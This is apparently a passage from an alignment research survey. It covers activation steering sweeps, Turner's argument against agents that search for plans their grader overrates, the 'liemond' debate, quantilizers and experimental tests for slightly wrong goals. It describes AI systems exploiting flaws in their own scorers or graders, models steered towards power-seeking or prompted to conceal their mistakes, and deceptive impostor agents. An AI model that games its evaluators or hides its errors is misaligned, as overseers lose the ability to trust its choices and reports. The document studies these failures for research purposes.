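### From activations to words

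A language model turns its final activations into a score for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be part of a word), and then turns the scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what steering does to these probabilities in a simplified model. They assume that each concept is a separate set of words and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. If word $z$ has probability $p(z)$ without steering, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

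$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ measures how much more probable the word is after the positive examples than after the negative ones, as an average difference in log probability.

This has the same form as the weights that the robot planner MPPI gives to plans, with $M$ as the scorer, so raising the steering strength is like lowering the temperature. In this model, steering is therefore a kind of selection, but it selects among single words by how typical they are of the examples, without estimating how good the finished text will be.

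In the simplified model, every word with a positive $M$ belongs to the target concept, but real examples may also favour unwanted words. The ratio of unwanted to wanted effects then stays the same only at low strength. Suppose neutral words have $M = 0$, wanted words have $M = 1$, and a few rare unwanted words have $M = 1.5$ because they happen to be common in the positive examples.

| Strength | Neutral words | Wanted words | Unwanted words |
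|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 6 | under 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 8 | under 1% | 14% | 86% |

At very low steering strength, unwanted words gain about 0.17 percentage points of probability for every point that wanted words gain. This figure rises to 0.36 by strength 2, and beyond strength 4 the probability of the wanted words starts to fall. A word's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the current average, which itself rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every word follows a curve with a single peak as strength increases. The exceptions are the words with the highest $M$, which eventually take nearly all the probability, and those with the lowest.

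They also derive the cost in general performance. The measure is cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. Near zero strength, the increase is

$$\tfrac12\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

where the bar means an average over contexts. Doubling a small strength doubles the wanted effect but quadruples this cost. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because training has already brought the model to the bottom of its loss curve, where a small step in either direction makes things slightly worse. A vector with no error at all would have the same kind of cost. A fall in general performance as the strength rises is therefore no evidence that the vector points towards a slightly wrong goal.

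### Eleven models at strengths up to 200

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to one with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. At each strength they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present.

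As steering strength increased, the concept usually became more common, following an S-shaped curve, though steering at early layers gave more erratic results. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and then levelled off. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell as steering towards "evil" increased.

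Cross-entropy levels off because the model normalizes its activations, rescaling them to a standard size. Suppose the original activations have length 10, and the steering vector has length 1 and is at right angles to them. At strength 1, the sum points almost in the original direction. At strength 100, it points almost along the steering vector, and rescaling leaves hardly anything of the original. The prompt then no longer affects the output. At strength 200, the most probable next words for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter". For "lying", they included "thieves" and "truth", which are related to lying but don't amount to telling a lie.

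The judge could not detect this loss of meaning, because its instructions were to count any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text. When the researchers steered a 1-billion-parameter model towards "evil", the judge also counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, so its scores rose early, at a strength that mainly produced gloomy text. A stricter instruction removed most of this rise.

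### Do wanted and unwanted effects rise together?

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, directly measured the unwanted effect that steering towards one value has on others. They built four steering vectors to make answers about climate questions emphasize accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to the future. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for social justice and duties to the future have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Since all four vectors have length 1, steering towards social justice at strength 26 also moves the activations by $0.87 \times 26 \approx 23$ along the vector for duties to the future. This unwanted movement grows in proportion to the steering strength, reaching about 39 at strength 45.

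They had a language model judge compare each steered answer with an unsteered one to find out whether the text changes in the same way. The target effect is the share of comparisons in which the judge found more emphasis on the intended value in the steered answer, with ties counted as half. Spillover is the same figure averaged over the other three values. For both measures, 50% means no effect. They also tested corrected vectors, made by subtracting each vector's overlap with the other three directions.

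| Strength | Target, uncorrected | Spillover, uncorrected | Target, corrected | Spillover, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 47.3% |

With uncorrected vectors, the target effect rose by 12 points while spillover stayed between 62% and 65%, so the two did not rise roughly in proportion, as Pan and colleagues write. If anything, the steering became more specific at higher strengths. But the sweep used only 20 questions, and they warn that a swing of 10 points between neighbouring strengths could be noise. In their main experiment, which used 200 questions at strength 26, the uncorrected target effect was 55.2% and spillover was 49.4%, both about 13 or 14 points below the figures from the sweep.

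The fixed ratio therefore describes the movement of the activations much better than it describes the text. Pan and colleagues found a likely reason when they tried to predict the judged emphasis from the steering strength. A linear prediction was accurate only for pushes smaller than 1% of the size of the activations, where steering has almost no effect, whereas useful steering needed about 15%.

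The correction removes a large component that the vectors share, which seems to make answers more opinionated in general. At strength 45, the corrected vectors produced spillover slightly below the no-effect level and a larger target effect than the uncorrected ones. In the main experiment, the correction widened the difference between target effect and spillover from 5.9 to 14.0 points. An experimenter who can identify an error in advance can therefore remove it at every strength, but can't do this for errors that only a search reveals.

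### Why reasoning gets worse

In other sweeps, the wanted behaviour increases while the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced much of this damage to attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model uses each earlier word. The model compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier word, and gives more weight to words whose keys match the query better. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of the weight.

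The steering vectors were added to the attention queries. This changes each word's matching score in proportion to the steering strength, but the attention weights depend exponentially on the scores. For example, suppose a price in the prompt has 60% of the attention weight, and each unit of strength raises the scores of all the other words by 1 relative to the price's score. The price's share then falls to 36% at strength 1, 17% at strength 2 and 7% at strength 3.

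Luo and colleagues varied how strongly they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction). Each behaviour increased until it levelled off, while average performance on other tasks fell steadily. For wealth-seeking and corrigibility, performance fell almost to zero. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, where guessing alone would get some answers right, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

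Their remedy, SKOP, removes the part of each vector that draws attention away from the most important words. It does this only in the worst-affected fifth of the attention heads, the units that carry out these comparisons. The table gives results at the strengths that worked best for steering. Behaviour scores run from 1 to 4, and task scores are percentages.

| | No steering | Ordinary steering | SKOP |
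|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

After the correction, the model keeps nearly all of the steering effect and most of its reasoning ability. The drop in performance therefore came mostly from how the vector was added to the network, rather than from the behaviour it produced.

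### Coherence and repetition in larger models

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a system prompt that told it to conceal its own mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They defined a strength of 1 as the distance between the average activations of good and bad answers. (The other studies use different units, so a strength of 26 in one and 200 in another say nothing about which push was larger.)

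A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. At the best settings on Llama, steering raised honesty to 62–77, with coherence of 87–89, and compassion to 71–78, with coherence of 87–95. Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so these figures reflect carefully chosen steering strengths.

Other settings did much worse. Adding the same vector at every token (uniform steering) to increase compassion made coherence fall sharply at high strengths in layers beyond the 30th. Uniform steering also lowered scores on three benchmarks at its chosen strength, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths. In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, it led to more repetition than the other methods, and conversations steered toward compassion became less coherent from turn to turn.

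Two selective methods did less damage than uniform steering. They change a token's activations only when these fall on the dishonest or dismissive side of a boundary. The method that moves activations further the deeper they lie on that side preserved the benchmark scores best. So much of the harm from uniform steering seems to come from changing activations that didn't need correcting.

### Degenerate output and a different goal

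High steering strengths can make a model perform badly in two ways that an average score does not distinguish. In degeneration, the model loses the ability to pursue any goal well. It repeats itself, ignores the prompt or makes mistakes on tasks unrelated to the steering. A steered maze network, for example, might bump into walls. In divergence, the model stays competent but pursues a goal slightly different from the one the experimenter intended, as when a steered maze network takes an efficient route to the wrong square.

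Most of the damage in these sweeps is degeneration, in which replies repeat themselves or no longer depend on the prompt. Such text cannot be a plan for anything. Fluent text can also be degenerate. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model steered towards power-seeking responded to a mathematics problem about pizza by claiming that the price was missing, although the prompt stated it. The reply was grammatical but no longer matched the question. With SKOP, the model solved the problem and still added the power-seeking content, so the shift towards power-seeking hadn't caused the mistake.

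The spillover that Pan and colleagues measured is closer to divergence. When asked how to get a landlord to improve the insulation, a model steered towards accuracy argued from cost savings and property values. With the corrected vector, it suggested measuring and photographing the insulation. Both answers were coherent, but the first pursued a neighbouring value. Still, emphasis in a single answer is weak evidence of a goal, because it doesn't show that the model would choose different actions to bring about different results.

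When steering changes how often a model wins a game, it can be hard to tell whether the model's goals or its competence changed. Herbster and colleagues steered language models playing the impostors in Among Us, who win by deceiving the other players, called crewmates. Selective steering with the honesty vector raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% using one method and 80% using the other. The impostors probably lost more often because they had become more honest, since the same vector also improved scores on a separate honesty benchmark. But they would also have lost more often if steering had made them worse at the game. Separating these explanations would require testing the steered models in a role where honesty is no handicap.

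### Steering the goal of a system that plans

None of these sweeps tests the prediction about approximate alignment. That prediction concerns an error of fixed size in a system that searches harder, whereas a strength sweep increases the error and keeps the amount of search constant. Suppose a planner ranks plans by their true value plus a bonus for some irrelevant feature, and the steering strength sets the size of the bonus. If true value and the feature both follow normal distributions, the formula for the noisy scorer gives the shortfall. In this example, the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.25 at strength 1 and 0.5 at strength 2.

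| | 10 plans searched | 1,000 plans searched |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Strength 2 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Doubling the steering strength makes the shortfall about three and a half times as large, whether the budget is 10 plans or 1,000. This would happen with any planner that follows its objective. The prediction is about how the shortfall changes between 10 plans and 1,000 at the same strength.

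A real test would need a network that plans and a vector that changes what it plans for. So far, researchers have found these only in separate networks. The Sokoban agents plan but have no known goal representation, while the maze network has something like a goal representation but may not plan.

An experiment could combine them by training an agent like the Sokoban one on levels with two kinds of box worth different amounts, then looking for a vector that changes how much the agent values one kind relative to the other. The experimenter would then vary the thinking time at each of a few small steering strengths, both on levels where the original and altered values favour different plans and on levels where they favour the same plan.

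The experimenter would need to check the agent's competence at every steering strength, using levels where both sets of values agree. If the agent solves fewer of these levels as the strength rises, the vector is damaging the network, and the agent's results on the other levels are weak evidence about its goal. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much damage to expect from any change of that size. At strengths where the agent remains competent, the experimenter could measure how much worse its plans are than the best ones under the original values, and whether that gap grows with thinking time.

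## The proposal to build agents that do not search for flaws in their own values

A planner that ranks plans by a score and acts on the highest will find that score's errors if it searches long enough. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, partly in work with Garrett Baker, argued that people should not build such planners and that a capable agent doesn't need to work this way. If he is right, small errors in an agent's values might do much less damage than the mathematics of selection suggests.

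### Caring about an outcome or about its evaluation

Turner criticizes a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. The designers want the actor to aim only for high grades. He thinks the design fails even if they achieve this, because such an actor has a reason to look for any plan that the grader overrates, whatever the grader is supposed to measure.

His example is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. Both versions of the boy behave the same way at first. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans a little higher if they involve him. The boy who cares about evaluations starts spending time near the gym teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger mistakes in her judgement, and eventually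 a meaningless scribble that she would rate absurdly high. The boy who cares about working hard ignores these opportunities because they don't involve working hard.

The grader can be part of the agent. The boy consults a mental model of his mother, so he can exploit her mistakes without deceiving her in person. Turner does not object to people grading an agent during training, since feedback can shape what the agent cares about without making the grades its goal.

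He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. This is partly because the problem looks just as bad for planting flowers or moving a strawberry as for human values in general, so a better description of the goal would not solve it. These are his judgements, not experimental results. He allows that nothing can fool a grader that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else, and that an actor with only a few available actions has few ways to cheat. His claim is about plans that the designers could not have specified themselves.

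He raises the same objection to an agent that applies a utility function to every possible plan and picks the one that scores highest. That agent has no separate actor trying to fool a grader, but its search includes every plan the function overrates, so the optimizer's curse applies in full. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction doesn't solve this, because the prior and the estimated error sizes may also contain mistakes, and a wide enough search will find those too.

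### Values that decide which plans come to mind

Turner's alternative resembles how people plan. Someone choosing next month's research project might compare three ideas. A bad mood may cause them to underrate one, but three sensible ideas are unlikely to include a disastrous one that looks excellent. They evaluate the ideas they have without searching for the plan they would rate highest out of all possible plans.

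In such an agent, values also act earlier, by influencing which problems it thinks about, what kinds of plans it generates and when it stops. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching for plans that seem better than they are would produce few diamonds, so it works on better ways to make diamonds instead.

Such an agent can still make terrible mistakes. Turner accepts the example of a boy who values hard work, reads some popular neuroscience, and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. The boy badly overrates this plan, and it kills him. Turner claims only that the boy wasn't searching for plans that he would overrate.

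The proposal can be put in numbers. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the plans that an agent thinks of are badly overrated, and that one of these wins whenever it comes up. With $n$ plans, the chance of a bad choice is

$$1 - (1-\delta)^n$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, an agent that considers ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing badly, and one that considers a million has a 63% chance. Turner's agent is safe if $n$ and $\delta$ both stay small. If the agent makes many decisions, $n$ or $\delta$ must be even smaller, because 10,000 decisions with ten plans each give it about a 10% chance of at least one bad choice.

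### Diamonds and "liemonds"

Critics replied that an agent can unintentionally select for its own errors. In a typical design, one network proposes actions, another predicts their results, a third estimates how valuable those results are, and a tree search looks for the actions with the highest estimated value. The search finds overrated results because they have high estimates, even if it has no information that the estimates are flawed.

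One critic illustrated this with "liemonds", cheap imitations that an agent's values count as diamonds because training was slightly off. The agent is considering three projects:

- It could simulate other superintelligent systems, some of them possibly hostile, to get ideas.
- It could research how to make diamonds.
- It could research how to make liemonds.

A reflective agent rejects the first project because the simulated systems might manipulate it, as Turner expects. It then picks the third project because liemonds take fewer resources to make than diamonds, so it can make far more of them. The people who trained it are horrified, but the agent sees no mistake because it wanted both diamonds and liemonds all along.

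The same critic pointed out that people do this too. Someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. The person sees this as a clever way to save lives, but in evolutionary terms it is a bizarre exploit, since the uploaded people would have no genes.

This is a serious problem for using Turner's proposal to protect against approximate misalignment. His distinction between outcomes and evaluations rules out an agent that wants high scores for their own sake. It doesn't rule out the liemond agent, which cares about outcomes, as he recommends, but slightly wrong ones.

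A defender of Turner's view answered that the agent won't choose to make liemonds unless it first thinks of doing so. It tends to propose the steps that training rewarded, which led to real diamonds, and making liemonds takes different steps. If it looks for more information about diamonds, most of what it finds will also be about real ones. The defender compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from a network trained to generate faces and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest. A direct search over pixels would find images that the classifier wrongly rates highly, but the defender would bet on getting five normal faces, because the generator hardly ever produces such images.

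The critic agreed about the faces. Picking one picture out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of selection, which is harmless if getting a misleading picture out of the generator takes more than that. But the critic doubted that a capable planner would stay below such a limit. For a planner that can think of opening a print shop to make money, counterfeiting is a similar idea, so greater ability makes plans like counterfeiting less rare.

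The critic also argued that a proposal network often learns from the value estimates and so picks up their errors. If the estimates are too high for blue diamonds, training strengthens whatever leads to blue diamonds, and an agent that later finds a bucket of blue paint may start painting diamonds blue. The proposal network would protect the agent only if it avoided the plans that the value estimates get wrong, and the critic saw no reason to expect that.

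Experiments give each side some support. When its scorer had few labels, Bakshi and Bose's robot did worse by taking the best of only 16 actions than by taking one at random. That experiment doesn't quite match the defender's case, because the planner had added noise to the trained policy's actions. Best-of-n experiments on language models use ordinary samples, and their clear losses came mainly from weak judges or large numbers of samples.

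Training also selects for whatever the grader rates highly, even if the finished agent has no interest in grades. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates several popular approaches to alignment by how able and motivated the main system would be to exploit its "helper", a model that assists in aligning it. It finds at least some risk in all of them, though the ratings are subjective. The article treats flawed helpers as a greater concern than an aligned main system that others could exploit, because a flawed helper can affect what the main system becomes aligned to. Turner's agent likewise needs training that gives it nearly the right values.

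### Whether nearly right values are good enough

Turner thinks that some differences in values are harmless. He expects that two people obsessed with diamonds would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, even if one preferred pink diamonds and the other white. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes a more general argument of this kind against the view that advanced AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe.

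She starts by noting that even after long reflection, two people would probably end up with somewhat different values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. Someone who argues that alignment will be imperfect must therefore also show that the system's values will be too far off, and nobody knows how close is close enough.

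Grace then asks how large the error would be and sees two things that could increase it. One is the limited number of training examples, though this error shrinks with more data. The other is a deceptive mesa-optimizer, which could have almost any values. If training doesn't produce one, she finds it plausible that the remaining error is very small.

Grace also questions the claim that value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single component out of human values could ruin the future. Without boredom, for instance, the best future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that the effect of removing one component entirely is little evidence about the effect of small errors in all of them. A human face is fragile in the same sense, since it no longer looks like a typical face without a nose, but networks that learn to generate faces almost never leave out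 the nose. A person drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network trained on many examples makes different mistakes.

Critics replied that generating faces is the wrong comparison, because a generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent pursuing a goal looks for the option that scores highest. A closer analogy is searching for the highest-scoring picture under a network that scores how face-like pictures are. That picture probably wouldn't look like a human face, since earlier attempts to optimize pictures against such networks gave poor results.

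Grace's defenders answered that nobody generates faces that way, and that the most probable point in a face generator's internal space gives a normal face. They thought a planner could likewise use a generator to stay close to realistic options. This helps only if the planner doesn't then optimize too hard when choosing among them.

A learned model can produce good examples of a concept and still give a bad example the highest score, as the translation models did with empty sentences. Grace's evidence supports the claim that networks can learn a complicated concept closely enough to produce good examples of it, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring example is good.

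Grace's starting point is also open to objection. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes a passage comparing classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They share human bodies, styles of thinking and even blogging communities, but at the extreme one group seeks bliss and the other nothingness. If small differences between people grow this much under optimization, a system whose values fall within the human range could still produce a future that most people would hate. Grace partly anticipates this objection, noting that anyone who expects such losses should worry about human disagreement as well as AI.

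In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) go through Grace's objections point by point and argue that existing work already answers them or that a slightly different version of the original argument avoids them. They also think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe.

### Limiting optimization during training

Some researchers accept that values will be slightly wrong and propose to limit how hard anything optimizes for them. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit on the training of general-purpose AI systems. They reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that actually satisfies its objective. A model can fall short of the best possible one in three ways:

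- The network may be unable to represent the best function (approximation error).
- The training data may differ from the situations the system will meet (estimation error).
- The training algorithm may stop before finding the best parameters (optimization error).

None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if they are all zero, which never happens in practice. The written objective also differs from what the developers want.

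Maier and colleagues apply the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, in which the outcome of optimization depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme merit. They argue that human preferences are too complex for an objective to cover fully, and that the error can grow in every direction the objective leaves out. They therefore treat the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimization is harmful, as a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance when optimization will become harmful, they want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to limit the model's capacity.

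Their claim about the breaking point is stronger than their claim about the default. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, some of which have benign outcomes. But by Yano and colleagues' formula, the breaking point can be extremely sensitive to small differences in the spread of errors. In a narrow task, people can estimate a safe amount of optimization pressure by checking true values, which is how the temperature is calibrated for a robot planner. They have no comparable way to check all the tasks of a system that does almost everything.

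The proposed limits reduce the optimization pressure on the learned objective, but within the paper's own framework they also make it less accurate. Stopping early increases the optimization error, and using a smaller model increases the approximation error. Both limits apply to training, so a developer could stop training early and still let the finished model compare a million plans before it acts.

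### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how strongly an agent selects for high scores when it chooses an action. It takes a base distribution $\gamma$ over possible actions, such as a model of what people would do, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

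The quantilizer makes each action that it keeps $1/q$ times as likely as before, and gives the others no chance. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and no action has negative harm, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_{a \text{ kept}} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even if the scorer rates the most harmful actions highest. Nobody has to know what the harm is to apply this bound.

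The scorer with the rare defect, for example, overrates one option in a thousand by 10 points. The overrated options rank at the top, so they make up 1% of the top-scoring tenth and 10% of the top-scoring hundredth.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Chance that the choice is overrated | True value, perfect scorer | True value, flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.67 | 2.43 |
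| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 3.37 | about 0 |
| 0.01% | nearly 100% | 3.96 | 1.75 |

With $q$ at 1%, the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-100, which averaged 2.27. Both methods can make an option at most a hundred times as likely as it would be without selection. The quantilizer can examine a million candidates without adding optimization pressure, because it still picks at random from the best hundredth. But the table shows that the entire gain from selection is lost when $q$ is badly chosen.

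The bound's usefulness depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in a thousand plans in that distribution is catastrophic, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% may choose a catastrophic plan a tenth of the time. Quantilizing each step separately also weakens the bound, since six decisions in a row with $q$ at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer can avoid this by ranking whole sequences and drawing once from the top fraction $q$.

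Turner raised the idea himself but was unconvinced. He asked which base distribution to use and where to set the threshold, and he doubted that any threshold would work if all plans start out equally likely. His own proposal raises a similar question, because an agent that thinks of a few sensible plans depends on the distribution those plans come from.

### How much selection a capable agent needs

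The critic described an agent that considers every possible future and weights each by $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is the future's utility by the agent's own values and $T$ is a small temperature. MPPI weights its sampled plans by the same rule. The defender of Turner's view agreed that such an agent would need values without exploitable errors, but didn't expect anyone to build a competent agent that way, because considering every future would take an infeasible amount of computation. The critic answered that efficient approximations exist for some kinds of world model, and that improving them would help the agent find overrated futures as much as good ones.

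Turner's side and the critics still disagree about how heavily a capable agent must rely on its own evaluations to select plans. Turner's side expects good habits of thought to produce good enough plans that the agent need only compare a few. The critics expect that an agent needs plans it would rarely think of by chance to achieve extraordinary things, and that it must use its own values to pick them out. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of human plans, illustrates the tradeoff between plan quality and potential harm. If the quality of human plans follows a normal distribution, lowering $q$ from 1% to one in a million raises the average quality from 2.7 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean with a perfect scorer. It also raises the limit on added harm from a factor of 100 to a factor of a million.

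Whether search helps probably depends on the task. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, adding search made one agent worse on nearly every control task, but a version that searched with more cautious value estimates did clearly better on the humanoid with hands. All of these agents had learned from true rewards on the tasks they faced. An agent considering a plan unlike anything in training has no such rewards to learn from, so it has to rely on its habits, its own estimate of the plan's value, or both.

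## What pattern of results would show approximate alignment

A slightly wrong goal is only one possible reason for a system to do worse by the true objective after searching harder. The search procedure itself may get worse, the system may mispredict the results of its plans, or its network may stop working properly when it runs for too long. A test for approximate alignment has to distinguish these causes, and it needs a task on which someone can compute the true value of whatever the system does.

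### Parts of the test

1. Vary only the search budget. The same trained system faces the same starting situations at each of several budgets.
2. Run a perfect scorer with the same search procedure at every budget.
3. Check at every budget that the system is still competent.
4. Calculate the shortfall at each budget and see whether it grows.
5. Improve how the system represents its goal, change nothing else, and see whether the shortfall shrinks.

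To vary only the budget, the tester has to use the same trained system at every budget, because search during training can change the scorer, as it did when Chang and colleagues added search to MR.Q. The tester also has to choose how to increase search, since a planner can compare more action sequences at once or replan more often. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares the two. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, one search through 9,000 action sequences succeeded in 67.4% of episodes, while repeated small searches through 1,920 sequences in total succeeded in 36.1%. On the maze task PointMaze, the repeated small searches did better, at 89.6% against 77.1%. The total number of action sequences is therefore a poor measure of budget unless the planner always divides them among searches in the same way.

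Without a perfect scorer, a tester would misread cases like Hopper, where harder search hurt even with the true reward. The shortfall subtracts that cost. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, derive a limit on how large it can get when a planner picks the best-scoring of $N$ fixed candidates. They assume that the scoring errors average zero, are independent of true value, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected shortfall is then at most

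$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this limit, and halving $\sigma$ halves it at every budget. Raising the search budget increases $N$, while improving the representation of the goal reduces $\sigma$, so in a convincing result the shortfall should change with both. The formula holds for errors from any source, though, so a growing shortfall alone does not show that the goal is wrong.

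Bakshi and Bose came closest to improving the scorer in graded steps. On the drawer task, they measured how the true return first changes as the planner begins to search. This initial effect improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, changing from harmful to helpful near 1,200 labels. A graded response is better evidence than a single comparison because few other causes would follow the number of labels so closely. However, the plate-slide results showed that more labels do not always repair the scorer where it matters for the search.

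### Rival explanations and their controls

Running a perfect scorer reveals how much loss the search procedure itself causes, but sometimes this isn't possible. Jia and colleagues use an easier check that needs only one known solution per task. Their planners rely on visual world models, networks that predict the visible result of a sequence of actions. The planner samples hundreds of sequences and scores each by how close its predicted result is to an image of the goal. It then samples again around the best few, and repeats this up to 30 times.

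When the planner fails, the researchers score the known solution with the planner's own scorer. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed a plan that the scorer would have ranked first. Otherwise, the scorer rated some bad plan at least as highly as the known solution.

On Push-T, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with a second. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the scoring caused all 67 failures with the first model. A search four times larger raised the first model's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, but its successes on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The second model's successes rose from 68 to 70 on Push-T and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though the Metaworld rise could be due to chance.

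*Errors in the model of the world.* The Metaworld failures look like exploitation of a wrong goal, yet the goal was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied the score to the real results of the plans, it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time. Applied to the predicted results, it did so 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If a plan really leads to $y$ but the system predicts $\hat y$, the total error in its score is

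$$V(\hat y) - U(y) = \big[V(\hat y) - V(y)\big] + \big[V(y) - U(y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the error in the goal. On Metaworld, the known solutions ended at a distance of 0 from the goal, but the world model predicted an average distance of 0.58. It predicted 0.32 for the planner's own choices, so the planner ranked them higher.

The control is to replace predicted results with real ones and run the search again. *IMWM* (2026) reports this experiment with the same scoring rule and search budget. Performance barely improved and got worse on one task, and the remaining failures came from the search. Bakshi and Bose's main experiments already included this control because their planner used the true physics. If a network learned its own search, an experimenter can't replace its predictions, but could start the network one step away from two finished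 outcomes, so that it has almost nothing to predict.

Jia and colleagues made two world models worse in steps by storing their numbers with fewer bits, while keeping the tasks and the planner the same. With one model, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. With the other, the share fell from 33% at full precision to 0% at 6 bits before rising to 100% at 3 bits. A tester who cannot improve a scorer could reduce its precision in the same way without changing the world model. This would imitate the representation error in the definition of approximate alignment, and the shortfall should grow with each reduction.

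Random noise can make a system score the same plan differently each time it considers it. The shortfall then grows with the budget even if the goal is exactly right. Averaging $k$ scores for each plan divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt k$. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the shortfall falls from about 11% of the perfect scorer's value to 0.5%. This averaging does not remove an error in the goal, because that error is the same every time. Averaging over separately trained scorers would spoil the control, since each network has its own representation errors and the average can cancel some of them.

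A harder search may take the system into situations unlike its training, where everything works less well. Bakshi and Bose's scorers ranked plans less accurately on the states that hard search visited than on the cloned policy's states in every exploited setting except HalfCheetah. But the window-open results showed that unfamiliar states are not a sufficient explanation.

One control is to draw all candidates from a fixed set. Jia and colleagues had the planner choose among random subsets of 30 recorded snippets from demonstrations, so a larger budget added candidates but none from outside the recorded set. More candidates raised the success rate from 47% to 63% on the Metaworld tasks where the model ranked the snippets best, and lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked them worst. The researchers sorted the tasks after seeing the results, so this comparison illustrates the method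 more than it tests a prediction.

A learned goal that is wrong only in unfamiliar situations is still wrong, so testers should not exclude such cases. Starting the system in those situations with a small search budget shows how much of the shortfall comes from the situations themselves and how much comes from searching harder.

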